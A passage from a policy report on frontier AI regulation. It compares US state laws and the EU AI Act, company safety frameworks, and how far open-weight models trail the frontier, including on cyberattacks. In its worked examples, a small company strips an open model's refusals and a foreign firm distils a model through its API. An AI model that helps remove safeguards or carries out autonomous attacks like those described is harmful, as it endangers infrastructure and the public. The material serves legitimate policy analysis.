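| Five covered at 0.2 each, fifty uncovered at 0.05 each | 97% | 92% |

An entity-level rule removes most of the risk when few uncovered developers have the capability, or when the covered companies are the most inclined to release it. The last two rows could describe the same capability a few years apart. At first the rule removes the risk completely, but once fifty small developers have caught up, it barely reduces it, even though each is fairly cautious.

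Developers' decisions are probably not independent, because they read the same research and respond to the same market. Dropping the assumption of independence can help or hurt the case for the rule. In the extreme case, one shared consideration determines all ten decisions, and whenever a covered developer would release the capability, all the uncovered ones would too. With the original probabilities, the chance of a release is then only 20 percent, and binding the covered five does not reduce it.

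Developers also influence one another. An uncovered company may be able to release the capability only because it learned the method from a covered company or distilled its model. If the rule blocked some of these routes and halved each uncovered developer's probability to 0.1, the chance of a release would fall from 75 percent to 41 percent. But if the covered companies' restraint left a gap in the market for open models and the uncovered developers' probabilities rose to 0.25, the chance would be 76 percent, slightly worse than with no rule. The effect of a rule on large developers may therefore depend less on their own releases than on how the rule changes other developers' abilities and incentives.

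### Releases by well-meaning developers

The coverage example takes the probabilities of release as given. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how such probabilities can arise from honest mistakes. In their model, *N* agents can each take some action that affects everybody. All of them want the common good, but each estimates the action's value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, and each agent has probability *p* of wrongly judging it positive, the chance that somebody acts is

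P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an action's true value is −1, and agents estimate that value with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent who acts on any positive estimate will wrongly act about 16 percent of the time. With four such agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) describes the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

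A secret can get out even when everyone known to have it keeps it. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and none had disclosed it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A rule binding only the four governments would not have stopped them.

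Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their evidence, although sharing it may be dangerous. They can also set a higher threshold for acting, by asking what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has declined to take it. In one version of the model, a lone agent would act on any estimated value above zero, but the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, since those who allow for their own fallibility suffer much less from it.

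An entity-level rule could make large developers apply this kind of caution, for example by requiring them to consult outsiders before releasing model weights. But the principle removes the excess of harmful actions only if everyone who could act follows it. A developer who isn't covered by the rule and has never heard of the principle can still release the capability.

The historical evidence for the principle is weak, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The formula also describes a problem only when the action is harmful. If a release would do more good than harm, having many independent developers protects against excessive caution. Bostrom and colleagues also note the reverse problem, in which any member of a group can block an action and the group does too little. A law that let each of several regulators veto an open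 release would create this problem. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger for a capability that is plainly dangerous than for a general-purpose model whose benefits and marginal risk are in dispute.

### Which party in the chain the law regulates

One company often builds a general-purpose model that another then adapts for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this as a game between a "generalist" and a "specialist". The generalist first invests in bringing the product to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety, and each pays for its own investment at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement it makes.

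In the simplest numerical case, with revenue split equally, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Suppose the law requires a minimum of 0.49 from the specialist alone. Safety then falls from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded the minimum. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market, so its most profitable choice is to invest nothing in safety. The specialist does all the safety work itself because it still makes a tiny profit.

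The loss is small in this case, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in their basic model it can occur whenever the two companies share the revenue. Some safety minimum just below the unregulated level will always backfire if it applies only to the specialist, while a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

Regulating both companies works far better. With minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1.0 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1.0, and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have preferred this outcome even without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep investing until the law made that commitment credible. In simulations of nearly 50,000 games that included performance as well as safety, rules that fell about equally on the two companies also tended to benefit both.

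The result is an argument against relying on weak use-based rules that apply only to businesses adapting a model, and for also placing duties on the model's original developer. It applies less to deliberate misuse, because the game assumes that both companies earn more when the product is safer, that they share revenue under a contract, and that the regulator can penalise either of them. Someone who downloads open weights and strips out the safeguards has no contract with the developer and gains nothing from safety, and the regulator may be unable to penalise them.

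### The time available to adapt

The year or two of warning implied by Ball's cost estimate is an example of what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", the gap between frontier models and widely available ones. During this period defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Pilz and colleagues had earlier described a similar "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Defenders can also prepare without AI. For example, hospitals can stockpile protective equipment, and power companies can rehearse recovering from an attack. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation this broadly, as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion.

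Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability through limited measures, such as keeping the newest models' weights private for a time. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation can begin before anyone has built them. Entity-level rules can help with both, because large developers hold the weights and have the earliest evidence of what the next models will do.

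Defenders can use the buffer only once they learn about the danger. In the cost example, if the cost falls sixfold each year, the capability will cost $10 million after 2.6 years. Defenders have 1.6 of those years left if the first developer takes a year to notice and report the capability, and none if it releases the weights before noticing.

If the probabilities in the coverage example are yearly and constant, binding the five careful developers delays the first release by only about two months on average. If the probabilities are swapped, so that the covered developers are the ones inclined to release, binding them delays it by about three years on average, long enough for some of the preparations Toner lists.

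The length of the buffer also depends on the attacker. A state or a large criminal organisation could afford a dangerous capability at $100 million, years before the price fell to $1 million and an individual could afford it. Defences timed for when anyone can run a dangerous model on a laptop would come too late against better-funded groups.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may sometimes be too short. Several new threats might arrive at once, or operators of critical infrastructure might be unable to change their practices in time. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then be widely available as soon as the technique spread, leaving no buffer. She applies the idea only to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

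## What current laws and company commitments cover

Three American states and the European Union have enacted laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and the legislature finished rewriting it the following March, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These laws determine which developers must look for dangerous capabilities and whom they must tell, so they strongly affect how much warning governments get of a new one.

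### Three state laws with the same triggers

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, so a company gains little by splitting itself up. Training compute includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. This settles one dispute over how to count compute for thresholds, but the law doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs.

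Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, respond to the results, secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their models internally. They must summarise their risk assessments at each release, and send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The civil penalty provision allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large frontier developers.

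SB 53 combines a model-based trigger with an entity-level one, and a company has to meet both before the main duties apply. The hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would cover more companies, because it has no revenue test. Under SB 53, a well-funded laboratory with few sales owes only the lighter duties, however capable its model. The framework SB 53 requires also has to cover only the developer's frontier models. A covered company could leave out a small model like o1-mini if training it took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

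New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word. Both shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raise the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Both also require large frontier developers to file a statement naming their main owners and to pay the cost of administering the law. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and can add further reporting requirements by regulation.

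Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), a law firm's summary, calls this the most significant difference between them, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going significantly further than the other states. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has complied with the law, including with its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the audit clause doesn't require anyone to test a model. An audit could therefore confirm that a company ran the tests it had promised without establishing that they were good tests.

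### What counts as a catastrophe

All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give a person expert-level assistance with biological or other unconventional weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that coached a criminal through an attack on a hospital network would therefore fall outside the definition, regardless of how much damage the attack caused.

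The definition also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". This is a limited version of the marginal-risk argument, because a developer may discount information from its model if it is also in a textbook, but not just because a rival's model provides it too.

California's legislature recognised that SB 53's trigger would leave a gap. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year from 2027, but the department must keep them aimed at models "at the frontier" and at "well-resourced" developers. The annual review could therefore correct an outdated compute threshold, but extending the law to developers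 behind the frontier would take further legislation.

### High-impact capabilities in the European Union

The AI Act instead gives its heaviest duties to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", regardless of the provider's revenue. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 uses compute only as evidence of these capabilities. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, but the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on factors such as its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

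Under Article 55, a provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains these duties in more detail and lists cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. SB 53 requires developers to publish their transparency reports, while similar obligations in the AI Act require disclosure directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

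Of the four laws, the AI Act comes closest to a capability-level trigger, but it measures capability against a standard that rises as the leading models improve. Suppose that in 2026 only the best models can disable a power grid. In 2029, a small company trains a model with the same ability using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the leading models are now far more capable. The new model falls below the threshold for the compute presumption and doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission could consider designating it, but Article 51 requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of a model that meets the main criterion. The ability to disable a grid might no longer meet that requirement, though a large number of users might.

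The definition of systemic risk creates the same problem, since it covers risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A danger that many ordinary models share is arguably no longer specific to the most advanced ones, although it may be worse because more people can cause it. One possible answer is to read "recorded" as permanent, so that an older danger still qualifies if the best models once displayed the capability behind it. That reading fits poorly with a definition that refers to the most advanced models. Article 51 also weighs against it, because it requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the "state of the art".

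The fixed compute presumption partly makes up for this. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 stays above the threshold even after better models appear, unless the Commission raises the figure or accepts the provider's argument against the presumption. The Act therefore covers the original expensive model more reliably than later, cheaper models with the same ability.

Under guidelines on the Act that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Below that, the company normally has no duties as a model provider. The Act spares providers of open-source models some paperwork, such as technical documentation, if they publish the weights and allow anyone to use, change and share the model. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic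 risk, so publishing the weights of a frontier model does not reduce its provider's duties.

The table sets the main provisions side by side.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the main duties | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
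| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and a yearly audit | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
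| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a tiny fraction of that percentage for the biggest developers. The American laws probably work more through publicity than through fines.

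### One dangerous model under all four laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Testing shows that, after a single instruction, the model can break into a power company's control systems and shut them down without further human help. The developer releases the weights anyway. Assume all four laws are fully in force and apply wherever these events happen.

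The developer is a large frontier developer in all three states, and its model is well above the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The cyber capability falls within the states' definition of catastrophic risk because the model acts on its own. The developer must follow its framework and publish a summary of its test results. Letting others modify or copy a model counts as deploying it, so an open release requires the same report as a commercial one. But none of the state laws prohibits the release, and the developer complies if its framework permits the release and it is honest about the risk. The AI Act is more demanding because it requires the developer to reduce the systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, although a recall would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

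#### A small company fine-tunes the open model

A company with $5 million in revenue downloads the weights and removes the trained refusals, using 10²² FLOP. The resulting model's total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP under the state definitions, which include the original training run. The company still isn't a frontier developer in California or New York, where the definition is based on the computing power that the developer itself has used. Illinois's definition is shorter and slightly more open to interpretation. Even if the company qualified, its low revenue would exempt it from the framework, the audit and the civil penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York law the same way for companies that only use, host or build applications on somebody else's model.

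In Europe, the company would count as the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning used more than about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the original model's training compute. The fine-tuning used less than a six-thousandth of that threshold.

The original developer retains some responsibility. If the altered model attacked a power grid and caused enough damage, the developer would probably have to report a critical safety incident, because its release had contributed to the harm. The developer might learn of the attack from the news, and its report would come too late to prevent it.

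#### A foreign company distils the model and releases the student

A foreign company could collect answers from a developer's API, use them to train a student model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and post the weights under an open-source licence. Being foreign wouldn't exempt it from state laws. The New York act, for example, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. But no state law would treat the student as a frontier model, because its training took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The company would therefore have no obligations under these laws, even if it earned billions.

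The AI Act can go further. The student's training compute is below the threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, but the student still has them if it matches the most advanced models, and the full duties then apply. The definition does not specify whether matching those models in only one capability, such as hacking, is enough. Without that classification, the foreign company would owe only the duties that remain under the open-source exemption, mainly a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data as training compute, so the company might have to include the computation used to produce the teacher's answers. They do not mention the computation used to train the teacher, which would push most students over the threshold if it were included.

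No law gives the original developer a clear duty to prevent the distillation. SB 53 and its two successors require a framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, but here the weights were already public. Keeping them private would not have changed the result, because distillation needs only the model's answers. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, which, according to a recital, includes protection against "model theft". A regulator could argue that large-scale distillation is a kind of theft, though the Act does not explicitly cover it. Controls on exporting weights or on access to computing power, which might stop a foreign company earlier, belong to separate federal measures.

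#### A researcher publishes the training method

If a university researcher works out how the developer gave the model its hacking ability and publishes a paper about it, none of the laws applies, because publishing a paper doesn't deploy a model. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, but the exemption would matter only if a university trained a frontier model itself.

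The developer also had no specific duty to keep the method secret. The frameworks that the states require must address model weights, but the list of required subjects does not include algorithms or research secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan cited the theft of a training method as one of their main reasons for regulating the whole company, yet no state explicitly required developers to protect such methods.

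| What happens | What the original developer owes | What the other party owes in the three states | What the other party owes in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the weights | States: framework, risk summaries and, in Illinois, an audit. EU: evaluation, reduction of systemic risk and security | No other party yet | No other party yet |
| (a) A small company fine-tunes them | States: an incident report if catastrophic harm follows. EU: continued risk assessment and reports of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing as a model provider, unless it uses over a third of the original compute |
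| (b) A foreign company distils the model and releases the student | States: nothing specific to distillation. EU: a security duty that may or may not cover it | Nothing below 10²⁶ FLOP | Copyright policy and data summary; full duties if the student has high-impact capabilities |
| (c) A researcher publishes the method | Nothing specific | Nothing | Nothing |

These results depend on the foreign company's compute and revenue. If it had used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earned over $500 million, it would have all the original developer's duties. But the example shows that the duties are consistently heaviest for the first developer before and at release, when it can still prevent the capability from spreading. Almost none apply to whoever holds the capability next, unless that party also runs a very large training project.

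### How earlier bills dealt with copies and distilled models

SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have followed a capability further, to companies that modified existing models. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. The company would then have become responsible for that model. For an original model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the bill's compute threshold is 30% of the training compute, close to the one-third threshold the EU later adopted.

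Anything smaller counted as a "covered model derivative". According to the law firm Pillsbury, derivatives included unmodified copies, copies altered after training, fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* extended the developer's obligations to these derivatives. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains that a developer could not make a model or a derivative available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm.

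This would have changed the outcome for the small company that strips out the refusals. The company would still have had no obligations, since 10²² FLOP is thousands of times too little, but the original developer would have had to consider such alterations before releasing the weights. That is the right time to consider them, because a release can't be undone. But the developer would also have had to answer for strangers' work that it cannot supervise, and an honest assessment of what fine-tuning can do might have ruled out many open releases. SB 1047 would have done much less about distillation, because a student trained separately on a model's answers is neither a copy nor a fine-tuned version of that model, so it falls outside the list of derivatives.

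In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous or more so. The law he signed a year later uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, adds a revenue test and drops the duties covering derivatives. It addresses his concerns about burdening innovation better than his concern about smaller models.

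New York's legislature addressed distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The bill defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined distillation broadly enough to include training on a larger model's outputs, with or without permission.

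The 2026 amendment removed the clause when it repealed and replaced the whole article, and the new definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. The clause would have had limited reach anyway, because the June 2025 version imposed duties only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. If the foreign company in the example had spent $6 million on its student and had never trained another frontier model, the student would have counted as a frontier model, but the company would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have covered large developers' own smaller models. It would have closed the gap that o1-mini exposed if o1-mini was a distilled version of o1 and cost enough to train.

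Other provisions dropped in the rewriting may matter more. The June 2025 version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the current law does not. The earlier version also required developers to test whether others could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. It treated stolen weights and "unauthorized use" as reportable incidents if they clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under current law in all three states, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury, death or a catastrophe. A government could therefore learn of a theft only after the thief had used the model, whereas a report on the day of the theft might have given power companies and hospitals weeks to prepare.

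Maximum penalties fell as well, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

The leading developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before any state required them, and the state laws leave most of the content to the companies. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum level of safety for the framework. Companies' promises therefore have legal consequences, and some of those promises depend on how competitors behave.

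Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, in effect since February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic would now delay development over serious risks only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy instead relies on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about Anthropic's models.

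Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires certain safeguards once a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. It may lower these requirements if another frontier developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind likewise warns in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

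Anthropic argues that a pause by careful developers alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. OpenAI appeals to marginal risk, arguing that refusing to provide a capability prevents less harm once people can get it elsewhere without restrictions. The coverage example partly supports both companies, since restraint by the careful developers alone did little to lower the chance of a release.

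The objection to such clauses is that they permit a race to the bottom. Suppose five developers release models with weaker safeguards one after another, and each concludes that its release raises the existing level of risk by 10 percent, which it considers small. Because each measures against the risk its predecessors have already created, the total rises by 61 percent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) without any developer breaking its own rule. Anthropic's condition has a different weakness. When several companies are competing closely, the pressure to cut corners is greatest, but none has a significant lead, so none would pause even if all had adopted the same pledge.

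OpenAI's conditions answer part of this objection. A company that must stay more protective than its rival can weaken its safeguards after the rival does, but it cannot go first or end up with the weakest safeguards. If every developer adopted the clause and kept to it, no decline would begin. But one careless developer is enough to start a decline, and the clause then lets the others relax their safeguards. The condition about overall risk should stop them if they apply it to the combined effect of everyone's releases. However, each company decides for itself whether it meets that condition, and has a commercial interest in finding that its contribution to the risk is small.

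Defenders can fairly reply that an unconditional promise means little if the company will abandon it under pressure. Anthropic's change of policy shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, and a published condition at least lets outsiders see in advance when the company will relax its safeguards. This reply is more convincing for misuse than for accidents. If a criminal can already download a model that attacks power grids, another company's refusal to help him achieves less. But a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm a company's own model could do if it escaped control. A second badly controlled model adds a separate chance of disaster, so a rival's conduct is a poor reason to relax the controls on a model's internal use.

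The state laws do little to limit these clauses. A large developer could put a rival clause in its framework, rely on it when a competitor releases a dangerous model, and still comply with SB 53. If it added the clause later, it would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. An Illinois auditor could check whether the company had met its own conditions but would have no legal power to reject them as too lax. The AI Act offers a firmer basis for objecting because its duty to reduce systemic risk does not depend on what the company has promised.

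The foreign company's open release in the example could trigger OpenAI's clause. If the student model was comparable and OpenAI regarded its maker as a frontier developer, the requirement to remain more protective than the rival would constrain OpenAI very little, because almost any safeguard on a hosted model is stronger than those on an open one. Distillation by a company outside the reach of the state laws could therefore lead OpenAI, which all of them cover, to loosen its safeguards.

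## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

Estimates of how soon a dangerous capability will spread can start from falling costs, as Ball's does, or from past lags between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Open-weight models suit this measurement because their release dates are public and anyone with the hardware can test them.

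Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the lag at two to seven months, much shorter than the year or two of warning that Ball's figures imply. Ball was estimating when developers with small budgets could build a capability themselves, but the leading open models come from companies that can afford large training runs.

### Finding the closed model that got there first

The basic method is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model, then calculate the time between their release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes suitable scores in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number.

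Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out on April 20, 2026 and scores 151.60 on the index. OpenAI's closed models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower, at 150.00 and 149.71. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's level on November 18, 2025, with 153.45. Kimi K2.6 therefore lags by 153 days, or about five months.

A small change in a model's score can greatly change its estimated lag, because the frontier advances in steps. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, its match would have been GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the lag would have been 256 days. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148.44 to 159.28, so an error of two points is quite possible.

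*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch, May 2026) averages the lag over many days and allows for ties. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch picked the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

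The average lag by this test was four months, or six if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. The estimate therefore depends on how leniently the open model is judged. Four months is the sensible figure for a defender who would rather prepare too early than too late.

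All these figures measure how long ago the frontier was where open models are now, whereas a power company wants to know how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. The two periods are equal only if open developers keep up the same pace. A sudden jump by a closed model can break the pattern without changing the measured lag for months.

### General capability

Early estimates of the lag were longer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, cites a 2024 Epoch report that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By October 2025, Epoch estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023, using its new index. Its 2026 estimate was four months, but the two estimates cover periods of very different lengths, and the method is sensitive enough that a one-month difference is weak evidence of a change.

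*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026) gives the newest estimate. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, because the index puts old and new models on a common scale. On the day their weights became public, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. The gap did not narrow steadily across these releases, which run from 2024 to the end of 2026.

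Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows how the lag grows between releases. Its weights came out on November 4, when the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days old. By December 3 no stronger open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag at release therefore understates how far open models trail the frontier on an average day.

A single index can suggest a trend that other tests do not support. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated open models' shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index to reach zero on that date. When Dborin repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. He noted that much of the models' overall improvement had come in coding. On December 3, Raschka's comparison had open models three months behind.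 That comparison used a different index, but it gives no sign that the gap had closed.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. On a test made for the newest models, older ones all score so low that their ranking means little. On an old test, the newest models all score near the maximum, so an open model can appear to have caught up, as Fogelson and colleagues' result for capped measures predicts.

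Public benchmark scores may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks.

The choice of starting date also shortens the measured lag. Epoch and Raschka both count from a closed model's public release, and both point out that laboratories may have had equally good models earlier and kept them private. This matters for entity-level rules because the quarterly summaries on internal use that SB 53 requires could in principle alert California to a capability before its public release. A government that waited for the release would have only the measured lag in which to act, and waiting for a quarterly report could use up most of that time.

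### Cyber capability

Open-weight models may trail by more or less in the abilities that worry governments most than they do on a general index. For cyberattacks, the most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It covers two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and uses two kinds of test.

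The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a weak cipher. They range from problems for a technically minded novice to ones for someone with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

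In the second kind of test, a model must carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated network, called a cyber range. One range has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

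From these results, AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The longer lag on the ranges matters because a real attack resembles a range more than a single puzzle. AISI gives it less weight, since it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full capabilities, so a determined attacker might find them somewhat more capable.

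CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 that July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) also placed it significantly below the latest frontier models. Part of that assessment used a benchmark built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not achieve the hardest levels of exploitation.

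GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on some tasks but well below the best closed models, because those models had just improved sharply. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models of February, which predated those gains. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the April gains as quickly.

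In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and report that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind. They published this on September 29, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has argued that such capabilities spread fast. But they report that CAISI, which assessed GLM-5.3 earlier that month, also ranked it as the most cyber-capable open model.

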